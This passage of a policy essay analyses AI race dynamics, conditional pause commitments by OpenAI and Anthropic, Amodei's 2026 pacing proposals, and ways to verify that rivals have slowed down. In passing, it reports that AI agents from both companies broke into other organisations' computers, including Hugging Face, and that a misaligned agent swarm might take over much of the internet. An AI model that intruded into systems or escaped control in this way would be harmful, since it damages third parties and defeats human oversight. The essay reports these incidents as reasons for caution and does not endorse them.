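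Greater care plays no part in this result, because every team in the model is equally willing to cut corners. Ash helps by being far ahead. Suppose Ash promises complete safety and keeps its promise. Armstrong and his co-authors don't consider this case, but the outcome follows from their rules. With a capability of 0.9, Ash now scores −0.1. Birch and Cedar can ignore it and race each other, and the risk is 90 per cent, just as if Ash had stayed out. The risk would have been lower if Ash had cut its own safety to 0.3 and won.

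The promise helps more if Birch is Ash's only rival. Birch can then overtake with a safety level just under 0.7, so the risk falls from 70 per cent to about 30. But if Ash had never entered, Birch would have had no reason to take any risk. Ash can keep its promise and still win only when its lead is at least *e*, and with that lead it would have chosen complete safety anyway.

The algebra also suggests a way for a careful developer to help without winning. The leader's safety depends on how badly its followers want to beat it. If Birch leads Ash by 0.3 and Ash's enmity is 0.3 or less, Birch does not need to give up any safety, however much it would hate to lose. A developer that would gladly see a safe rival win therefore makes it easier for that rival to stay safe. The benefit disappears if a hostile third team is close behind.

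### Models with other assumptions

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a team gains speed by skipping precautions. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead lets each company choose what share of its compute goes into making models more capable. Companies hurry because the earliest has the best chance of a commercial prize, and because each counts only part of the danger that its speed creates. With three similar companies, that part is a third.

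In Gan's example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. If they all followed a rule chosen to suit their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Adding a company makes each of the others race harder if the number of companies doesn't affect the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the others may slow down slightly when a new one enters, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

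Gan takes the assumptions of 18 months and 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't evidence about real companies. Delay is also especially valuable in the example because Gan assumes that researchers learn about safety at a steady rate, whatever models they have to study. Anthropic argues that some safety research needs the most capable models. If Anthropic is right, slowing the race would improve safety less than Gan calculates.

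A closer race can also be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn more about a technology over time. Each can deploy it now or wait until it understands the risks better, and both would rather lose the race than see a disaster. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the one behind doesn't deploy anything risky until it has caught up. But a hostile state that is only a little behind will gamble, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The draft compares this to runners near the end of a race, where someone slightly behind has the most reason to take a shortcut.

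On this account, Ash could do harm by pulling ahead of a capable rival that hates losing, whereas in the 2013 model a larger lead always helps. The results differ because states can wait on this account. A state that expects to catch up and understand the technology better has something to lose by taking a risk now.

An experiment gives some evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, better-paid unsafe development. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of losing their own winnings, to as much as 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants made more unsafe choices when they fell behind or when their opponent had just made one, and fewer when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses. The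 volunteers also risked only their own winnings, whereas a company that loses control of an AI system endangers everyone.

Stafford and colleagues also question whether safer technology always makes a race safer. A state may hold back its most powerful system because it is too dangerous. If the system becomes somewhat safer, the state may decide to use it, and the overall risk can rise. Drivers do something similar when they speed up because their car has better brakes. If Ash's safety research persuades Birch to release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, the research loses some of its benefit. The benefit is clearer if Birch was going to release the system anyway.

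A race may also offer the competitors a chance to cooperate. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, compared careless development to pollution in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Each company may gain by spending less on safety, though all of them would prefer that nobody did. In the paper, companies "cooperate" if they keep up an acceptable level of precautions, and they can still compete on everything else.

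Let *p* be the chance that the other company cooperates. In their framework, cooperating makes sense when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Here *a* is the value of cooperating with a company that also cooperates, and *b* the value of cooperating with one that doesn't. The value of exploiting a cooperative rival is *c*, and *d* is what each company gets if both are careless. Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. A company should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If a fine for careless development lowers *c* to 6, the threshold falls to a half. But if *c* is 12, the company does better by not cooperating, however likely its rival is to cooperate.

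A careful entrant can make cooperation easier by letting others check its work, which raises *p*. It can also campaign for laws that lower *c*. Care alone may achieve little if rivals would gain by exploiting it. Askell and colleagues assume that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they admit this may be wrong, because companies that enter a market later can often copy the pioneer and do better. If coming first matters less than they assume, companies have less reason to rush. They also point out that an AI race may have no finish line. Companies might compete for years to stay slightly ahead, which would give them more chances to reward or punish each other than a contest decided by a single system.

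*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It starts from two assumptions held by people who want America to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has reason to attack the rival's data centres first. A system strong enough to defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of an obedient system could overthrow their own democracy.

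They conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This resembles the middle range of Grace's game, in which each player does best by copying the other.

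*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a case where America should build. Suppose America thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead. This national version of the anyway argument treats China's 20 per cent as fixed. If an agreement that both sides could verify brought that figure below 10 per cent, America should hold back.

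Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Without one, racing would be even less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, argues that the size of a catastrophe may not deter anyone. If the same disaster hits every player whoever causes it, it lowers the value of acting and waiting equally, so only the fear of coming second affects the choice. This requires the danger to be the same whether or not a given player holds back. If holding back makes a disaster less likely, a large enough disaster should deter a rational player.

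### A break-even sum

None of these models gives a realistic figure for the risk that a new company adds or removes, but a simple sum shows what its founders have to believe. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that catastrophe is 15 per cent likely if the careful company gets to dangerous AI first and 30 per cent likely if anyone else does. If the company enters, its chance of being first rises from zero to 20 per cent. The total risk becomes

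0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 per cent,

so entry saves 3 percentage points. It does more harm than good if it also adds more than 3 points by speeding up the race.

Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how much each year of delay lowers the risk. If a year lowers it by half a point, the company would have to bring dangerous AI forward by more than six years to cancel its benefit. If a year lowers it by 3 points, one year is enough.

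The result depends heavily on which rival the careful company displaces. If it takes its 20 per cent entirely from a rival that is almost as careful, with a risk of 18 per cent, its entry lowers the overall risk by only 0.6 points. The companies most likely to replace Anthropic at the frontier are the ones closest to it in care, according to the Future of Life Institute's grades.

Rivals still win four times out of five in this calculation, so changes in their behaviour matter a great deal. If they copy enough of the careful company's methods to lower their own risk from 30 per cent to 26, the overall risk falls by 3.2 points, more than the whole benefit of the careful company sometimes coming first. But if the careful company hires away its rivals' most safety-minded people and the rivals' risk rises to 32 per cent, the overall risk goes up by 1.6 points, which cancels over half of that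 benefit.

The calculation also assumes that the first dangerous system settles the outcome, so it overstates the benefit if Birch finishes a careless system a month after Ash. Founders making it should use the level of care they expect to have when they reach dangerous AI, which may be lower than the level they start with.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as entrants

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Its clearest effect on Google came when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it as a general chatbot, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. After ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company then announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. That April it merged its two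 main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, put a chatbot into its search engine the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Early users got the chatbot to threaten and insult them, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations.

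This is strong evidence that OpenAI hurried its rivals into releasing products. The evidence that OpenAI brought dangerous AI closer is less direct, because Google already had the Transformer and large language models of its own. But OpenAI had shown how much such models improve with scale, and ChatGPT persuaded investors and large companies to spend far more on them. These developments very likely moved the frontier forward by more than a few weeks.

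OpenAI's entry also led others to enter. A group of its researchers left around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each company presented itself as an answer to the faults of those already in the race. The Future of Life Institute now grades xAI far below OpenAI and Google DeepMind on safety, so a careful entrant helped bring about a much less careful developer.

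People also questioned how careful OpenAI itself was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, including members of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. They complained that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. A company that enters the race to be careful still needs investors, who expect products.

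Anthropic tried to avoid speeding up the race by keeping the first Claude for research in 2022. This was expensive, because the company gave up the chance to release a successful chatbot before OpenAI did. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out, so it can't have set off the rush of that winter by launching a product.

The restraint didn't stop the rush, and Anthropic's existence may have contributed to it. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI had heard rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot before launching ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's leaders didn't want their former colleagues to release a chatbot first. If so, a careful company can speed up a rival by building a model, even without releasing it.

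Anthropic also became less cautious about advancing the frontier. At least one early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, reportedly understood that the company had a policy against advancing it, though some employees remember this as a general aim rather than a promise. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model outperformed its competitors on most common tests. In February 2025 it introduced Claude Code, which lets a model work on software largely by itself. OpenAI released a similar tool within two months and Google within four. Anthropic was plainly one of the companies setting the pace, though it may have made such tools arrive only slightly sooner, since they were already an obvious next step.

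Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic, accepts that the company probably worsens the race and shortens the time available. He still thinks it does more good than harm on average, because frontier companies can do useful things that outsiders can't, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. His examples are showing how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting suitable regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

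Carlsmith is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic's overall effect is good, and he thinks the company has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction. He also shares the worry that it employs too much of the field's safety talent. His judgement is informed, but it rests on comparing the present industry with one in which Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI, and nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved in that case.

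### The "race to the top"

Amodei calls the good effect that Anthropic hopes to have on its rivals a "race to the top". One company adopts a good practice, and customers, employees and governments begin to ask its competitors why they haven't done the same. When the competitors copy the practice, the first company loses its advantage and has to find another. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its precautions and the others follow.

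The best example is the safety framework, a document in which a company says which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions it would then take. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published one in February 2025.

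The order of events fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. The nonprofit now called METR had helped to develop the idea and was urging every leading company to adopt it. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. An outside organisation and two governments therefore did much of what the race to the top is supposed to do. Anthropic contributed by showing that a company could adopt such a policy and still compete, which probably made it harder for the others to refuse.

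Companies also copied the form of the practice more reliably than its substance. SaferAI gave most of the frameworks poor scores, and some companies later weakened theirs. Companies can compete to publish better documents while spending little more on safety.

California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and support from an AI company made it harder for others to argue that the rules were unworkable. Anthropic gives this kind of influence over policy as a reason for being at the frontier. But it had been much less supportive of a stricter Californian bill in 2024. It asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and said only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. A company that makes its money by selling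 frontier models has an interest in lighter rules, so its influence can weaken regulation as well as strengthen it.

Rivals have copied technical work too. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2023 that they could pick out recognisable concepts inside a small language model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published larger studies using similar methods the next year. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards against biological misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI took comparable precautions with a new product in July, but it already had its own framework for such cases and might have taken them then even if Anthropic hadn't acted.

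Some safety work also makes products more attractive. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which they saw as a step towards systems that do what people want. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The method made models more helpful and less offensive, but it also helped start the commercial race. In terms of the break-even sum, it lowered the risk from each system while bringing powerful systems nearer.

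Gan's example suggests that copying precautions may not make up for extra speed. If every company used a quarter of its compute for safety instead of a twentieth, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 54, far above the 4 per cent that a slower common pace achieves. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. The figures in the example depend on how much safety research a unit of compute produces, which nobody has measured, and a sudden advance in control methods would make copying precautions far more valuable.

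Rivals have copied Anthropic's safety practices, and they have copied its products at least as quickly. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and released a competitor to Claude Code two months after its launch. A new developer's effect on the speed of the race is easier to see than its effect on safety, because companies announce products and investments publicly, while a catastrophe prevented by a copied precaution would leave no trace. Even so, founders who counted only the benefits would have badly misjudged OpenAI's entry, and the case for Anthropic's entry depends heavily on whether it makes other companies' most dangerous future systems safer.

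Founding a company also has different effects from keeping it going. By 2026 investors had already put money into Anthropic's rivals, and those rivals had learned from its products. Closing Anthropic would not reverse any of this, so someone could think that founding it was a mistake and still want it to continue. Someone could also support the founding but want the company to close, because a company that did little harm while it was small may speed up the race much more once it leads.

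## Slowing down on condition that rivals do

A developer that fears both the technology and its rivals can promise to hold back as long as they do. This suits the middle range of Grace's game, where each player wants to stop if the other stops and to build if the other builds, so the players mainly need a way to trust each other. A prisoner's dilemma is harder because each player gains by building whatever the other does, so a promise to stop means little without a penalty for breaking it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the AI companies in a prisoner's dilemma. They would be in the middle range of Grace's game instead if they feared their own systems enough, since building alone would then be too risky.

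### What two companies promise

OpenAI wrote a condition about rivals into its safety framework in April 2025. The framework normally requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a system with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development once a system reaches "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "may adjust" these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

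1. It confirms rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
2. It acknowledges publicly that it is making an adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It still keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

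Anthropic's original promise to pause did not depend on what its competitors did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had set out the protections each level of capability would require, and would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with three commitments that depend on competitors.

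In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In the third case, a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

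| Competitors | Anthropic, since February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None close behind | Delays until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Applies its full requirements |
| Close, and all have strong protections | Delays until it matches them | Applies its full requirements |
| Close, and at least one has weak protections | No commitment to delay | May relax its requirements if that competitor releases a high-risk system |

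The bottom row is the situation in the anyway argument. It is the most likely one, because the leading American companies were within weeks of each other in early 2026 and some of their rivals had published no safety framework. Anthropic's two promises to delay would therefore rarely apply. They also cover only very advanced models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

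Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April it added a sentence to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still in the July 2026 text, saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the three commitments don't cover. Anthropic describes the April revision as mostly clarification. The added sentence is a statement of intent, and outsiders couldn't show that the company had broken it.

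Anthropic's reasons are the independence and care premises. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company also complained that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and had been slow to act on safety.

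Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that the promise was binding. One commenter on the piece objected that if the promise had always depended on others, the policy could have said so directly. The commenter has the stronger argument. A condition written into a promise lets people who rely on it see in advance when the promise will lapse, while a right to revise the promise later does not.

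### The risk that one developer adds

OpenAI's third condition and Anthropic's reasoning both rely on marginal risk, the difference one developer makes to the total risk. The AI researcher David Krueger thinks this is the wrong standard. He imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous to study them, with security so poor that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering a second laboratory with equally poor security wouldn't make the first one acceptable.

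His practical objections concern what happens when every company uses the standard. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk, each can call its share small while the total approaches ten points. A company can also take a large risk in small steps, each only slightly worse than what its rivals have already done. OpenAI's fourth condition limits this by requiring the company to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. But every careful company could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless one, which would then set the standard for the whole industry. Anthropic warns of much the same outcome when it explains why it can't pause alone.

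Krueger first estimated that with three to ten frontier developers, each would account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. That estimate is too high when the total risk is large. Suppose each of three developers has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence, and whichever finishes first has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 89.3 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent if there were only two developers, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points. Krueger accepted this correction, but the example also supports his argument. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds 2.9 points, but those shares total less than nine points, which leaves about 80 points of risk that no developer counts as its own.

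Defenders of Anthropic reply that its founders think the company lowers total risk, which is the leverage premise, and never claimed that it adds only a little. Krueger answers that he is attacking marginal risk as an accepted rule for policy, whatever any one company's reasons are. The rule does leave out the effect of conditional restraint, because it takes rivals' behaviour as given, and conditional restraint is meant to change that behaviour. Ten companies that each measured only their own contribution to the risk might never discover that they would all prefer to stop together.

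### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that everyone slow down (Amodei, 2026). He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

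By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
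3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second would help only if companies could trust each other's reports, and the evaluators are partly meant to make that possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time. He also wants tighter controls on chips and stronger measures against theft and distillation.

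These measures follow from a limit he places on the second step. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because slowing by more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. This limit is a problem for his plan, because he says "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, while measured leads over Chinese and open-weight developers are mostly between four and nine months.

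### How much time a lead buys

A little algebra shows when Amodei's limit holds. Let *L* be the lead in months. Suppose the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed while the followers continue at a fraction *f* of theirs. The gap closes after *L*/(*f* − *s*) months, and by then the leaders are behind their old schedule by

delay = *L* × (1 − *s*) / (*f* − *s*).

If the followers don't slow at all, *f* is 1 and the delay equals *L*, whether the leaders stop completely or only ease off. That is Amodei's rule. If the followers also slow, the same lead buys more time. With the leaders at half speed:

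| Followers' speed | Delay from a 4-month lead | Delay from a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (*f* = 1) | 4 months | 9 months |
| 80 per cent | 7 months | 15 months |
| 60 per cent | 20 months | 45 months |
| 50 per cent or less | no limit | no limit |

So a nine-month lead could allow Amodei's extra year without any agreement with China, if Chinese developers slowed by a fifth when American developers halved their speed. With a four-month lead, Chinese developers would have to slow down more.

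There are good reasons to expect Chinese developers to slow down somewhat if American ones do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind a leader. Distillation is the largest part, but followers also save money by waiting. Training environments, for example, may cost a tenth as much after a few months. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

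The effect would take time, however. When the leaders slowed, followers would still have several months of published models and proven methods to catch up with, and the leaders' existing products would still be on sale. The lead would therefore probably shrink faster at first, then more slowly as followers used up what they could copy. A calculation with a constant *f* leaves this out, and nobody has measured *f*.

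How much of their lead the leaders lose also depends on how they slow down. The Institute for Progress, whose estimate ChinaTalk uses, estimates that leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which it thinks would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. By the lag formula, giving up half that compute would shorten the lead by only a quarter, to about ten months, before accounting for distillation, which would narrow it further. ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to reduce the American lead but not eliminate it.

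A smaller gap in compute leaves less room to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts total US compute at about nine times China's, but says a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, a 3.5-fold advantage amounts to a lead of less than six months. Halving the American laboratory's compute would cut that lead to two and a half months.

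Parrack still thinks the United States can slow down and stay ahead. He argues that its real advantage is compute, which can increasingly be used to run AI researchers as well as experiments. If American companies set their research spending at twice China's, they could keep extending their lead and use the rest of their compute for safety and products. Even if both countries had equally good models, America could run about nine times as many copies. He also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks, since accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The argument is much weaker if chips reach China in large numbers, or if the Chinese government pools its companies' compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

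Leaders could instead keep building at full speed but release each model later. ChinaTalk argues that this would largely preserve their lead over Chinese companies. If following the leaders saves Chinese companies six months, holding models back for another six months would deprive them of about six months of teaching material. Testers would also have more time to look for ways each model could be misused. But the delay would do little to prevent the leading companies from losing control of their unreleased systems, which would keep getting stronger.

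### How large a lead is enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States would feel freer to slow down once it was further ahead. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In her December 2026 reply to Amodei, she argues that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better", because the length of the lead in months matters less than a general fear of China. Whenever tests show China behind, people point to some other Chinese advantage that might soon close the gap.

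Talent is one of these supposed advantages. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including the head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

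Another is China's abundant electricity, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and it can't make up for the chips that Chinese developers lack. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* gives electricity more weight, arguing that China is adding capacity much faster than America and would be foolish to accept a limit just as its advantages grow. The two views are about different periods. Electricity probably couldn't change the race during the temporary slowdown Qian considers while chips are scarcer than power, but it might matter a great deal over ten years.

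Qian disputes the claim that China has more data because its government watches its citizens so closely. She points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web's content, that China's largest platforms block outside crawlers, and that Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Developers in both countries therefore start from much the same, mostly Western, internet. Post-training, which needs specialised data that surveillance doesn't produce, is the growing part of the work. Qian reports that it is projected to take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024.

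Qian makes a strong case that these three advantages are poor reasons to refuse a slowdown now. Her claim that no lead could ever reassure Washington is a political prediction, which she doesn't prove. Washington could test it by stating how large a lead it would need. If it wanted a year's delay and expected Chinese developers to keep going at full speed, it would need a lead of 12 months. If it expected them to slow to 80 per cent of full speed when American companies went at half speed, it would need just over seven months. If American companies reached the stated lead and officials still asked for more, that would support her prediction.

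### What was tried in 2026

Employees acted before their companies did. In July more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It asked only for the means to slow down, though some wanted an actual slowdown. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, told Axios, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

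After their own models had broken into other organisations' computers, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work without making the pause conditional on anyone else. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer.

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Moonshot had matched it on one index by early November. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. It also says that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop alone for a few weeks and stay near the frontier, but they are poor evidence about a pause of six months or a year.

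Amodei's proposal won quick support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposed slowing down because he wanted to keep the lead over China and believed that "whoever wins AI wins". Critics of the industry also objected. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't trust the companies to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The leading company benefits from rules that keep everyone in their current places, though such rules could still make the world safer.

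The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic had begun working with its own embedded evaluators. This essay, from November, goes further than the first and proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

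Amodei admits in the same essay that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards better practices but also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this is a bad trade-off because even the best practices on offer are "woefully inadequate" and a company could set a good example from second place.

OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November. The company wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve, and wants developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for shared measures of progress. So at the end of the year both companies were asking for common limits on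 speed, which the accord they had signed did not include.

The United States and China have agreed on less. At their September summit they set up a line for reporting AI emergencies and promised to meet again within two months. Xi didn't agree to slow down, and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan a Cold War playbook. Both governments could accept the aim Xi put to Trump in November, keeping AI under human control, and still build as fast as they like. The emergency line may help contain an accident, but neither side could use it to check what the other is training.

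### Checking that others have slowed

A conditional agreement needs something to limit, a way to measure it, and enough warning for the honest side to respond if the other cheats. OpenAI proposes to measure progress mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

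Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and the result is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same unseen text and allows for the different ways models divide text into tokens. But perplexity mainly reflects pre-training. A company could greatly improve its model through reinforcement learning without changing its perplexity much, which is a serious gap now that post-training uses so much of the leading companies' compute. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it. Inspectors also need access to a model to measure its perplexity, so they can't use the measure to find a hidden model.

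Compute is easier to see from outside. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, these would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Inspectors could look for such a site in satellite images and electricity records, and compare their findings with the sales records of the few factories that make advanced chips.

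Inspectors who find a data centre still can't tell what its chips are doing. A cluster that serves customers can also train models, and reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers because most of the work consists of generating answers. Inspectors would need usage logs, devices on the chips or people inside the building. Embedded evaluators work inside companies that invite them, but it is much harder to imagine China admitting foreign inspectors to its best laboratories, or America admitting Chinese ones.

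Smuggled chips are another problem. Epoch AI's central estimate is that enough of them had reached China by the end of 2025 to power more than 20 such runs at once. Inspectors who began counting today would have to find hardware that its owners have already tried to hide.

Better methods make the task harder every year. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of chips needed for the original 100-day run falls as follows:

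| | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| After one year | 9,700 | 4,800 | 1,800 |
| After two years | 3,200 | 800 | 110 |
| After three years | 1,100 | 130 | 7 |

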